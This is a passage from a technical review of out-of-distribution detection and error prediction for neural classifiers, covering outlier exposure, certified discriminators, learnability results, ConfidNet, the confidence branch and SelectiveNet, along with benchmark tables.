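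Where both densities are zero, the formula becomes 0/0 and training does not determine the output. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore recommend outliers that cover the whole space of possible inputs. They also use the formula to explain why density models detect new classes so poorly. If the outliers are uniform noise, p_out is constant and the classifier ranks inputs by p_in alone. A perfect density model is therefore equivalent to a classifier that separates familiar pictures from noise, and that task hardly requires telling a dog from an airplane.

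### How the three designs are related

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out the score that each design would produce after perfect training. Every score can be written using only r, the probability that the input is familiar, and c, the highest class probability if the input is familiar. The separate classifier estimates r.

The table applies their formulas to two pictures given to the cat-or-dog network, so K is 2. Picture A is very probably familiar but shows both a cat and a dog (r = 0.9, c = 0.6). Picture B is equally likely to be familiar or an outlier, but if it is familiar, it is clearly a dog (r = 0.5, c = 1).

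| Design | Score | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier, or 1 minus the probability of the extra class | r | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Extra class, using the highest ordinary class probability | r × c | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Outlier exposure | r × (c − 1/K) + 1/K | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Outlier exposure reverses the order because it gives more weight to the choice between classes. In the extreme case, a familiar picture that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog scores 0.5 whatever the value of r, the same as an obvious airplane.

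If the training outliers match the unfamiliar inputs that appear in use, r is the best score and c only adds a bias. If they don't, c can help because it depends only on the familiar data. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest r × c as the safest choice for a developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs to expect.

They tested the designs on CIFAR-10, with outliers from OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs. The table gives the FPR@95 (lower is better). The average covers seven test sets and leaves out OpenImages.

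| | New OpenImages pictures | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 63.7% | 47.9% | 60.4% | 53.0% |
| Separate classifier | 0.0% | 6.2% | 83.8% | 23.5% |
| Extra class, r | 0.1% | 2.4% | 72.0% | 18.8% |
| Extra class, r × c | 1.7% | 7.5% | 55.2% | 16.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 3.5% | 9.6% | 54.1% | 15.2% |

On average, all the designs do far better than the baseline, and the differences among them are smaller. The results are worse on CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much like the familiar ones. The separate classifier recognised almost every new picture from the collection that supplied its outliers, but it accepted more CIFAR-100 pictures than the softmax baseline did. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, every design trained on outliers did worse than the baseline. The baseline accepted 80.6% of the unfamiliar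 pictures, outlier exposure accepted 84.6%, and the separate classifier accepted 96.5%, which is slightly worse than a random ranking.

Bitterwolf and colleagues got better results by training the familiar-or-not classifier together with the main network. They built one network with K + 1 outputs, K for the classes and one for familiarity, so that the two tasks shared all layers except the last. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average for r alone from 23.5% to 19.6%, and using r × c instead lowered the average to 16.0%. The main network's accuracy did not fall. The familiarity output can also learn from unlabelled familiar inputs, which outlier exposure cannot use directly.

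### Generated outliers

A developer without a suitable collection of outliers can train a network to generate them. Lee and colleagues (2018) trained a generator to produce examples at the edge of the familiar distribution, together with a classifier that learns to assign those examples equal probability across all classes. The idea is that examples just outside the familiar data teach the classifier more about the boundary than obviously unfamiliar ones do.

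*Cascade Watchdog*, whose autoencoder missed 653 of 10,000 pictures of clothing, used generated outliers to train its second stage. The generator takes the 16 numbers with which the autoencoder encodes a handwritten digit and produces an altered version of that digit. It is trained to make the altered image's distance from the original digit, and its distance from the autoencoder's reconstruction of the altered image, both close to a chosen value. Each output starts from a different training digit, so the generated images spread around the familiar data instead of repeating a few pictures. Their average reconstruction error was 4.14, below the autoencoder's alarm threshold of 5, so they resemble the inputs that the first stage lets through.

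Over ten training runs, the second stage caught an average of 40% of the 653 missed pictures without rejecting any digits. At a stricter setting, it caught 77% and rejected 3% of the digits. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points at the stricter setting. The developers chose the generator's distance value based on the final results of the whole process, which would overstate the system's performance if those results came from the same clothing pictures.

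Generating outliers removes the need to collect them, but the generated outliers are close to the familiar data only by the generator's measure. Here that measure was pixel-by-pixel error, and an altered digit with a small error may have little in common with the new classes that appear in use.

### Rare skin conditions as outliers

Medicine provides real outliers that are close to the familiar data. Many skin conditions are too rare for a classifier to learn each one, but in one earlier study, hundreds of rare conditions together made up about 20% of the cases. In *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Google researchers Roy and Ren (2022) describe a classifier for 26 common conditions that also has to recognise when a case is none of them.

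The data included 199 rare conditions, each with fewer than 100 samples. The team used 68 as outliers in training, 66 to tune the system and the remaining 65 to test it. The rare conditions in the test were therefore new to the system, as they would be in a clinic.

The team gave each of the 68 rare training conditions its own output, instead of grouping them into one extra class, and added a second loss for the coarser choice between common and rare. The monitor's score is the sum of the rare conditions' probabilities. If three of them get 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 and the others get 0, the score is 0.45, even though no single rare condition is likely.

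This design detected the unseen rare conditions with an AUROC of 0.794, compared with 0.756 for the ordinary extra class. It also outperformed the extra class by 2.0 to 2.3 percentage points with the three other kinds of pretraining tested. The labels on the outliers were therefore useful. Even so, the monitor ranked about one in five pairs of a common and a rare case in the wrong order.

Roy and Ren also compared the designs by assigning penalties to their mistakes. A wrong diagnosis carried a penalty of 1 point, whether the condition was common or rare, and declining to diagnose a common condition carried a penalty of 0.5. The new design had the lower estimated penalty at every threshold. They acknowledge that the point values are simplifications.

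### Certified discriminators

An attacker can try to fool a monitor by altering an unfamiliar picture by amounts too small to see, and outlier exposure gives no protection against this. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) combines outlier exposure with a small separate classifier, called a discriminator, whose output can be bounded for every alteration up to a fixed size.

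The bound is calculated layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, and each input lies between 0.49 and 0.51 after any permitted alteration. The unit's output then lies between 2 × 0.49 − 0.51 = 0.47 and 2 × 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.53. These limits become the input range for the next layer, and so on to the last. Training minimises the usual loss on familiar pictures. For each outlier, the loss uses the upper limit on the discriminator's "familiar" output instead of the actual output, so the discriminator learns to reject the outlier and all its permitted alterations.

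The whole system's probability for class k is:

p(k|x) = r(x) × p(k|x, familiar) + (1 − r(x)) / K

Perfect training with outlier exposure would give outputs of this same form, but here r comes from the discriminator. If there are ten classes and r cannot exceed 0.3 for any permitted alteration of a picture, the system's confidence cannot exceed 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37, even if an attacker fully controls the main network's answer.

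Meinke and colleagues tested the system with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar data. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

| | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, strongest attack found | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 95.0% | 0.94 | 0.00 | none |
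| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.97 | 0.00 | none |
| Discriminator alone | – | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Combined system | 95.0% | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The main network detects ordinary unfamiliar pictures, and the discriminator limits the damage when an attack fools the main network. A constant added to the discriminator's logit controls the balance between them. Training gives familiar pictures and worst-case outliers equal weight, which makes the discriminator too likely to classify pictures as unfamiliar in normal use. In the combined system above, the constant is 3, which multiplies the odds of "familiar" by about 20. A larger constant brings the system closer to plain outlier exposure and weakens the guarantee.

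The design also stops a network from becoming more confident as inputs move farther from the training data, which standard networks do in almost every direction. The discriminator's last hidden units output only zero or positive numbers, and the final layer's weights are all negative, so as the activations grow, r falls towards zero and every class probability approaches 1/K.

These guarantees are modest. An AUROC of 0.53 under attack is a large improvement on 0.00, but it is barely above the 0.5 that a random ranking would score without an attack. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the guaranteed values ranged from 0.09 to 0.23. Meinke and colleagues report that no current method, including theirs, can give a useful guarantee for FPR@95, which is closer to what a user with a fixed threshold needs. The bounds hold only for alterations of unfamiliar pictures, so an attacker could still alter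 a familiar picture, such as one of a dog, to make the system misclassify or reject it.

### When detection can be learned at all

All these designs require assumptions about unfamiliar inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) studied whether an algorithm could learn to detect such inputs without those assumptions, from familiar examples alone.

In their framework, a detector h gives each input one of the K class labels or the label "unfamiliar". A domain D consists of a familiar distribution, an unfamiliar distribution and the share α of inputs that are unfamiliar. The detector's risk is R_D(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h), where R_in and R_out are its average losses on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable for a set of domains and a class H of detectors if some algorithm A satisfies, for every D in the set:

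E_S[R_D(A(S))] − inf_{h∈H} R_D(h) ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n → ∞

Here S is a sample of n labelled familiar inputs, and the same bound ε(n) must hold for every domain. This means that with enough familiar data, the algorithm must come close to the best detector in H, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

Fang and colleagues proved that this is impossible if the set contains all domains, except for trivial classes H. A version of the earlier example shows why. Suppose familiar inputs come from N(0, 1) and half of all inputs are unfamiliar. In one domain the unfamiliar inputs come from N(2, 1), and the best detector rejects everything above 1. In another they come from N(−2, 1), and the best detector rejects everything below −1. Each of these detectors has an error rate of 15.9% in its own domain. The familiar training data have the same distribution in both domains, so no amount of them lets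 the algorithm adapt its detector to the domain it is in. The best compromise rejects inputs more than about 1.34 from zero and has an error rate of 21.7% in both domains.

If α is also unknown, learning requires the following for every α from 0 up to, but not including, 1:

inf_h [(1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)] = (1 − α) inf_h R_in(h) + α inf_h R_out(h)

The left side is the lowest risk that a single detector can reach. On the right side, the detector for familiar inputs can differ from the one for unfamiliar inputs. In the example, a detector that accepts everything has R_in = 0 and one that rejects everything has R_out = 0, so the right side is zero. The left side is 0.159 when α is ½. The condition fails when the two distributions overlap, because the best threshold then depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

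Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions. For example, it is enough that the number of possible inputs is finite, familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, and H contains every possible detector. The algorithm can then memorise the familiar inputs and reject everything else. Digital images form a finite set, but there are 256^3072 possible colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so the result gives no practical assurance for training sets of realistic size.

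Another result applies when there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each of them and every ε > 0, H contains one detector h that satisfies both of these inequalities for every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it:

R_in(h) ≤ inf R_in + ε and R_out(h) ≤ inf R_out + ε

A single detector must therefore work for all the unfamiliar inputs that could occur. Training it on example outliers can make the problem easier by ruling out some possibilities, but only if the unfamiliar inputs that occur in use resemble those examples.

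### Outliers that do not match the inputs in use

To test how far an extra class generalises, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reliably detect hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The formula for the separate classifier predicts this pattern. Hamsters are rare in both sets of training pictures, and a hamster's score depends on which set it resembles more.

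A training set with only two classes of outliers is unusually narrow. Developers would normally use thousands of kinds of pictures. But the CIFAR-100 results of Bitterwolf and colleagues, who drew their outliers from a very broad collection, suggest that variety alone does not remove the problem.

Outlier exposure can also make the main network worse at its own task. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one in the standard way and one with outliers from a set of other small photographs. They tested both under covariate shift, using pictures from other collections and pictures with 15 kinds of distortion, such as blur, fog and snow. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10%. They argue that a network trained to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs is also less able to recognise an unusual-looking dog.

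Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures also fell. In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, however, it hardly changed, at 95.1% with outlier exposure and 95.2% without. The size of the loss probably depends on the outliers and training settings, which differed between the two teams. A separate classifier cannot cause this loss because it does not change the main network's weights, but it may reject blurred pictures of dogs that the main network would have labelled correctly.

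### Tests on text and time series

The argument for training on outliers is that developers often know something about the inputs that will arrive. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a language model that summarises BBC news articles. The monitor takes the model's internal features for each word or word fragment and computes a squared distance, d², from the familiar articles. It can be trained on familiar text alone. When outliers are available, it treats exp(−d²) as the probability that a text is familiar and learns to separate familiar texts from outliers. For example, d² = 0.1 gives a probability of 0.90, and d² = 3 gives 0.05.

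The outliers came from C4, a large collection of web pages, and the test texts were articles from other news outlets, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. The monitor's AUROC rose as the team increased the number of outliers from zero towards 10,000. It had less room to improve than most monitors, because its average AUROC without outliers was already 0.989. General web pages probably resemble news articles and Reddit posts more than OpenImages resembles CIFAR-100, which would make outliers more useful in this test. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the boundary may be in the wrong place if the outliers differ from the texts the monitor receives in use. They add that good outliers can be hard to find. For example, a factory can record hours of machines running normally but few examples of each defect.

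A fair test must separate training outliers from test outliers, which can be done to varying degrees. New pictures from the same collection are the weakest test, as the near-perfect OpenImages results show. The dermatology team used different skin conditions from the same clinical setting. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) went further in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* and separated the outliers by type of shift.

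The experiments used 158 datasets of measurements over time, such as heart signals, movements and sounds, and treated each in turn as the familiar one. In "near" tests, the unfamiliar data came from the same type of source as the familiar data, and in "far" tests it came from other types. Monitors for the near tests trained only on far unfamiliar data, and monitors for the far tests only on near unfamiliar data. The training method makes a network give similar features to two altered copies of the same unfamiliar example and different features to familiar examples. The monitor then measures how far a new input's features are from those of the familiar data. The table gives the FPR@95.

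| | One variable, near | One variable, far | Several variables, near | Several variables, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 12.9% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| With outliers | 12.6% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| With outliers and blending | 12.5% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 3.0% |

Outliers of the wrong type helped in three of the four cases, though usually only slightly. They hurt in the far tests with several variables, where the near outliers were few and similar to one another. Blending outliers with other training examples to create intermediate cases turned this loss into a small gain. How the outliers were used mattered more than whether they were present. In the near tests with several variables, a network trained as a familiar-or-not classifier, with the same distance measure, accepted 13.3%, more than twice as many as the new method without outliers. Standard outlier exposure accepted 76.1%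 in those tests, and the softmax baseline accepted 62.5%.

Training with outliers also lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on the main task of classifying familiar data. It fell from 82.5% to 79.1% on the datasets with one variable and from 81.7% to 80.7% on those with several.

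## Networks trained to predict the main network's errors

Training a monitor on outliers teaches it to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but does little to help it detect errors on familiar ones, such as an ordinary photo of a dog that the main network labels "cat". To detect these errors, a developer can run the main network on labelled examples and train an auxiliary network to predict how well the main network does on each one. Researchers have built such error predictors for both image classifiers and language models.

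The most direct training target is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Three designs for image classifiers from 2018 and 2019 are trained less directly. ConfidNet estimates the probability that the main network assigns to the correct class, the confidence branch learns when the main network would benefit from seeing the correct label, and SelectiveNet learns which inputs to reject.

### ConfidNet and the true-class probability

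*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConfidNet, which is trained to predict the probability that the main network assigns to the correct class (the true-class probability).

If the cat-or-dog network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a dog, the softmax baseline's confidence is 0.9 even though the answer is wrong, while the true-class probability is 0.1. Switching to the true-class probability lowers the scores of wrong answers only, because the two measures are equal when the answer is right.

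Let p_y be the true-class probability and K the number of classes. If p_y is above 1/2, the answer is right, because the class probabilities sum to one and the other classes share less than 1/2 between them. If p_y is below 1/K, the answer is wrong, because the highest of the K probabilities is at least their average, which is 1/K.

With ten classes, a true-class probability between 0.1 and 0.5 doesn't show whether the answer is right. For example, if the correct class gets 0.3, the answer is right when the other nine classes share the remaining 0.7 equally, at about 0.08 each, but wrong when one of them gets 0.6. Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between right and wrong answers in this range on CIFAR-10. They suggest this is because deep networks tend to be overconfident, which pushes the true-class probability towards 0 or 1.

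The correct class of a new input is unknown, so ConfidNet has to estimate p_y, the probability that the main network assigns to that class. The guarantees do not extend to these estimates. For example, ConfidNet may estimate 0.6 for a wrong answer when the actual p_y is 0.05.

### Training ConfidNet

The developer first trains the main network in the usual way, freezes it, and records p_y for every training example. ConfidNet is a stack of five fully connected layers that reads the main network's features just before its final layer and outputs a number ĉ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these five layers to minimise the squared error:

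L = (1/N) Σ_n (ĉ(x_n) − p(y_n|x_n))²

Here x_n is the nth of N examples and y_n is its correct class.

In a second phase, the developer copies the encoder, the part of the main network that computes the features, and trains the copy together with ConfidNet. The main network keeps the original encoder, so its answers stay the same. Corbière and colleagues lower the learning rate in this phase and switch off dropout, the random disabling of units, to keep the copy close to the original. On CIFAR-100, the second phase raised the AUPR, with errors as the positive class, from 71.3% to 73.6%. The second encoder roughly doubles the computation, because every input passes through both encoders.

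Training with the squared error worked best on CIFAR-10, with an AUPR of 49.9%, compared with 48.0% for a standard right-or-wrong loss and 44.0% for a loss that compares pairs of answers. Corbière and colleagues think the true-class probability helps because it carries more detail. For example, a wrong answer with a true-class probability of 0.45 is much closer to being right than one with 0.01, but both get the same right-or-wrong label.

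### When ConfidNet can improve on the baseline

A short calculation shows where any improvement has to come from. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives its answer a probability of p, and answers to inputs with the same features are right with probability q. The true-class probability is p when the answer is right and 1 − p when it is wrong. The estimate with the lowest squared error is the average of the two:

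ĉ = q p + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If the main network's probabilities are accurate, q equals p and the estimate is p² + (1 − p)². This increases with p when p is above 1/2, so ConfidNet ranks answers in the same order as the softmax baseline. For example, it outputs 0.82 when p = 0.9 and 0.52 when p = 0.6.

ConfidNet improves on the baseline only if it can use the features to identify inputs on which the main network's confidence is misleading. If the main network assigns 0.9 confidence to its predictions for dogs photographed from behind but is right about only 60% of them, the estimate for those pictures falls from 0.82 to 0.58.

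*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) compared ConfidNet with the softmax baseline over five training runs. On CIFAR-10, at a threshold that accepts 95% of right answers, ConfidNet also accepted 45.1% of the main network's errors, compared with 49.2% for the baseline. This error rate is called FPR@95. ConfidNet's AUROC was 0.921 and the baseline's was 0.912. In the 2019 paper, the same comparison gave an FPR@95 of 44.9% for ConfidNet and 47.5% for the baseline, so the size of the gain varies between experiments.

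The gain was largest for a small handwritten-digit classifier with one hidden layer, where AUPR rose from 47.3% to 59.7%. On road scenes, where the main network labels every pixel, the 2019 paper reports that AUROC rose from 0.844 to 0.850.

### The confidence branch

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, train the main network and the monitor together. The monitor is a branch that reads the same features as the final layer and outputs a confidence c between 0 and 1. During training, c determines how much of the correct label the system mixes into the main network's probabilities:

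p′_k = c p_k + (1 − c) y_k

Here y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. DeVries and Taylor call the added part a hint. The loss combines the usual classification loss on the adjusted probabilities with a charge for low confidence:

L = −log p′_y − λ log c

Suppose λ is 0.25 and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.2 for a picture of a dog. With c = 1 there is no hint, and the loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. With c = 0.25, the adjusted probability is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.8. The classification loss falls to 0.22 and the penalty for the hint is 0.35, for a total of 0.57. Training therefore pushes c down on this picture. After training, the system gives no hints and uses c as the monitor's score.

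The best c for a given true-class probability p_y follows from setting the derivative of the loss to zero:

c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p_y)), or 1 if this is larger than 1

With λ = 0.25, c is 0.2 when p_y is 0, 0.5 when p_y is 0.6, and 1 when p_y is 0.8 or more. The branch thus learns an increasing function of the true-class probability, which ConfidNet estimates directly.

The formula also explains why DeVries and Taylor often saw c reach 1 on all training examples, since p_y rises above 0.8 on more of them as the main network improves. To prevent this, they adjusted λ after every update to keep the average of −log c near a fixed budget, 0.3 in their main tests. They also gave hints on only half of the examples, because the network sometimes relied on the hints instead of learning difficult distinctions.

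DeVries and Taylor compared the branch with the softmax baseline at detecting unfamiliar pictures, not wrong answers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and a mixture of other photographs as the unfamiliar data, the branch lowered FPR@95 on three types of network, from 40.9% to 28.9%, from 36.1% to 23.3% and from 41.6% to 19.2%. The main networks' accuracy hardly changed.

When no unfamiliar pictures are available, the main network's wrong answers can be used to choose the threshold. The threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones also separated familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones fairly well, though it was stricter than necessary in every test. On one of the three networks, this threshold removed the branch's advantage, giving it an average error rate of 12.7% against 11.8% for the baseline.

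### SelectiveNet

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) builds the decision to reject an input into the main network. According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), this was the first design to change a network's architecture specifically for selective classification. The network has three sets of output layers, or heads, that share all earlier layers. The prediction head gives the answer, the selection head outputs a number between 0 and 1 that is used to decide whether to accept that answer, and a third head is used only in training.

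The developer chooses a target coverage C, and the first two heads minimise:

mean(ℓ × g) / mean(g) + λ × max(0, C − mean(g))²

Here ℓ is the prediction head's loss on each example. The first term is the selective risk, and the second penalises coverage below the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32.

Suppose there are four training examples with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, and the target coverage is 75%.

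| Accepted examples | Selective risk | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| The three easiest | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| The two easiest | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2.10 |

The selection head learns to reject only the hardest example. As its output g falls on that example, training improves the prediction head less on that example and more on the inputs that the system will answer.

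Early in training, the network has no useful features yet and might settle on a poor choice of examples to reject. An extra head prevents this by learning the ordinary task on every example, so the shared layers keep learning from the whole training set. Its loss counts for half of the total.

Coverage on new inputs can differ from the target. A network with a target of 75% accepted 80.2% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures. The softmax baseline was further off, accepting only 64.2%, when its threshold came from the training set, where confidence is higher than on new pictures. Geifman and El-Yaniv fix this by choosing the threshold on n new inputs, which need no labels. With probability 1 − δ, the true coverage is then within √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of the target. For 5,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.9 percentage points.

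With coverage corrected in this way, SelectiveNet had a lower selective risk than the softmax baseline in almost every comparison.

| Coverage | CIFAR-10: softmax | CIFAR-10: SelectiveNet | House numbers: softmax | House numbers: SelectiveNet | Cats and dogs: softmax | Cats and dogs: SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 1.39% | 1.40% | 1.91% | 1.62% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 0.89% | 0.82% | 1.10% | 0.93% |
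| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.61% | 0.53% | 0.68% | 0.35% |

At 90% coverage, SelectiveNet and the baseline each accept 9,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. SelectiveNet misclassifies about 219 of those it accepts, and the baseline about 260. These counts combine all groups of pictures, and *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that rejecting uncertain inputs can widen differences in accuracy between groups.

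SelectiveNet loses some ability to classify the inputs it rejects. When Geifman and El-Yaniv plotted its features for CIFAR-10 images, the classes of the rejected images were mixed together, while an ordinary network still separated those classes fairly well. A developer who later wants an answer for a rejected input may therefore need another network.

### Too few errors to learn from

An error predictor needs examples of errors, but a large network may make almost none on its own training set. ConfidNet is trained to predict the probability that the main network gives to the true class. When the main network's answer is right, this equals the highest class probability, which is the softmax baseline's score. If every training answer is right, ConfidNet can therefore at best learn to reproduce the baseline's scores.

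The confidence branch's budget causes a different problem. If −log c must average 0.3, the geometric mean of c must be about 0.74, even if the main network gets every training example right. The branch must then assign low confidence to some easy examples. DeVries and Taylor observed this on small datasets and report that it quickly made the confidence estimates worse.

They responded with aggressive data augmentation, shifting and flipping the training pictures and covering random patches of them so that the network would keep making mistakes. This makes new errors easy to produce, but errors on altered pictures may differ from the errors the network makes on ordinary ones.

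Data that the main network has not trained on give a more realistic sample of its errors. Corbière and colleagues tried this by holding out 10% of the labelled examples. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), with errors as the positive class.

| | Softmax baseline | ConfidNet, training data | ConfidNet, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one hidden layer | 47.3% | 59.7% | 38.2% |
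| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | 36.1% | 45.5% | 31.9% |
| House numbers | 46.2% | 48.6% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.4% | 53.7% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.3% | 73.6% | 73.8% |

On the first three tasks, training on held-out data made ConfidNet worse than the baseline. The main networks classified over 97% of the handwritten digits correctly, so 6,000 held-out digits contain fewer than 180 errors. On CIFAR-100, the main network was right on 95.6% of its 45,000 training pictures but only 66.0% of the 5,000 held-out ones, or roughly 2,000 errors and 1,700 errors respectively. The two versions of ConfidNet performed about equally well on this task. Holding out more data would supply more errors but leave less for training the main network, which might make it less accurate.

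Outliers can provide unlimited examples of failure, but they have no true-class probability, so the developer would have to set their target to zero. Training on them does more to widen the range of failures a monitor can detect than to make up for the shortage of errors on familiar inputs.

The shortage of errors matters less when a task produces many answers per input, as in the road scenes, where every pixel counts as an example. Corbière and colleagues also tested an alternative target, the true-class probability divided by the highest class probability, which equals 1 for every right answer and is below 1 for every wrong one. This target gave a higher AUPR than the original on the road scenes (51.4% against 50.5%) but a lower one on CIFAR-10 (48.8% against 49.9%). When there are few errors, nearly all of its training values are 1, so it carries little information.

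A network trained to predict errors in one setting may also predict them poorly in another. Corbière and colleagues used ConfidNet to adapt a network that labels street scenes in a computer game so that it could label photographs of real streets. ConfidNet selected the network's most reliable pixel labels on the photographs, and a new network trained on them. The new network's average overlap with the correct labels was 47.6%, and it rose to 49.0% when they also trained ConfidNet to produce similar patterns of confidence on game images and photographs. This correction requires images from the new setting, but they don't need labels.

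### Tests by other researchers

Jaeger and colleagues tested ConfidNet and the confidence branch on six image datasets, some harder than those used in the original papers. They kept the main network's architecture and training procedure the same wherever possible. The table gives AURC, the average selective risk, on familiar images.

| | Softmax baseline | ConfidNet | Confidence branch |
|---|---|---|---|
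| Wild animals (iWildCam) | 6.23% | 14.30% | 9.58% |
| ImageNet objects (BREEDS) | 0.82% | 0.83% | 0.97% |
| Tissue samples (CAMELYON) | 1.01% | 0.50% | 3.38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.02% | 7.27% | 9.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.56% | 0.53% | 0.52% |
| House numbers | 0.49% | 0.48% | 0.73% |

ConfidNet beat the baseline on three of the six collections, but only slightly on two of them. On the third, the tissue samples, it halved the AURC, but results varied so much that Jaeger and colleagues ran the experiment ten times. Its AURC on the wild animals was more than twice the baseline's. The confidence branch beat the baseline only on CIFAR-10, one of the two collections on which DeVries and Taylor had developed it.

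Covariate shift did not change the comparison much. When Jaeger and colleagues distorted the CIFAR-100 images with blur, noise and similar effects, the baseline had an AURC of 28.9%, ConfidNet 29.0% and the confidence branch 32.7%. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, ConfidNet did slightly better than the baseline, at 8.9% against 9.3%.

The CIFAR-100 result conflicts with the tests by Corbière and colleagues, in which ConfidNet had an AURC of 10.8% and the baseline 11.3%. Their main network made more errors for ConfidNet to learn from, which may explain part of the difference. Even in their tests, averaging many passes through a network with randomly disabled units did better than ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, with an AURC of 10.1%.

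Jaeger and colleagues did not test SelectiveNet. *Towards Better Selective Classification* examined recent methods that add a selection head, as SelectiveNet does, or an extra output for abstaining. It found that selecting inputs by the main network's own class scores gave better results than the selection mechanisms these methods introduced. It attributes the methods' good results to a main network that generalises better, not to those mechanisms.

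### The training objective and the score

SelectiveNet adds a new score for ranking the main network's answers and also changes the loss that trains the network, which may improve the answers themselves. ConfidNet changes only the score. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the score, a researcher can train a network with SelectiveNet's loss and then rank its answers by their highest class probability. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* notes that this is possible for any network that outputs class scores.

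Jaeger and colleagues' results allow this comparison for Deep Gamblers, a 2019 method that adds an output for abstaining. Its loss reduces the penalty for a wrong answer when the abstention output is high. In the table, the first two columns differ only in the training loss, and the last two differ mainly in the score. All values are AURC on familiar pictures.

| | Ordinary loss, softmax score | Deep Gamblers loss, softmax score | Deep Gamblers loss, abstention score |
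|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | 5.26% | 5.48% | 10.10% |
| ImageNet objects | 0.78% | 0.71% | 1.10% |
| Tissue samples | 0.69% | 0.43% | 0.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.70% | 6.63% | 8.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.52% | 0.53% | 0.54% |
| House numbers | 0.48% | 0.46% | 0.57% |

The new loss improved results on four of the six datasets, but the learned score then made them worse on five of the six. Both softmax columns average 50 passes with randomly disabled units, which gives them some advantage over the abstention score. But on CIFAR-100, averaging improved the ordinary baseline only from 7.02% to 6.70%, far less than the gap between the last two columns.

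Results at full coverage also show the effect of the loss, because a system that rejects nothing does not use its score. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) describes a method that adds an abstention output and uses the main network's own predictions to guide its training. On CIFAR-10, its error rate at full coverage was 6.05%, compared with 6.12% for Deep Gamblers and 6.79% for an ordinary network, so both methods had more accurate main networks before they rejected anything. At 90% coverage, the rates were 1.93%, 2.19% and 2.89%. The figures for the older methods come from their original papers, so other details of training may also have contributed to the differences.

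Geifman and El-Yaniv list the same 6.79% error for SelectiveNet and the softmax baseline at full coverage, so their main comparison does not show whether the new loss improved the answers. Some evidence comes from another experiment, in which they trained SelectiveNet for one coverage and then moved the threshold to reach a different one. The table gives the selective risk on CIFAR-10.

| | 70% accepted | 80% accepted | 90% accepted |
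|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for 70% | 0.32% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Trained for 80% | 0.34% | 0.86% | 2.40% |
| Trained for 90% | 0.51% | 0.79% | 2.43% |
| Softmax baseline | 0.42% | 1.05% | 2.89% |

Results at 80% and 90% coverage suggest that SelectiveNet's advantage comes from a general improvement in the network, not mainly from concentrating on the inputs it will answer. All three versions beat the baseline at both coverages, and the version trained for the coverage being tested did not have the lowest risk in either case, although the differences were small. If concentrating on those inputs were the main cause, that version should have had the largest advantage. At 70%, the version trained for 90% did worse than the baseline, so matching the training coverage to the test coverage may matter when a system rejects many inputs.

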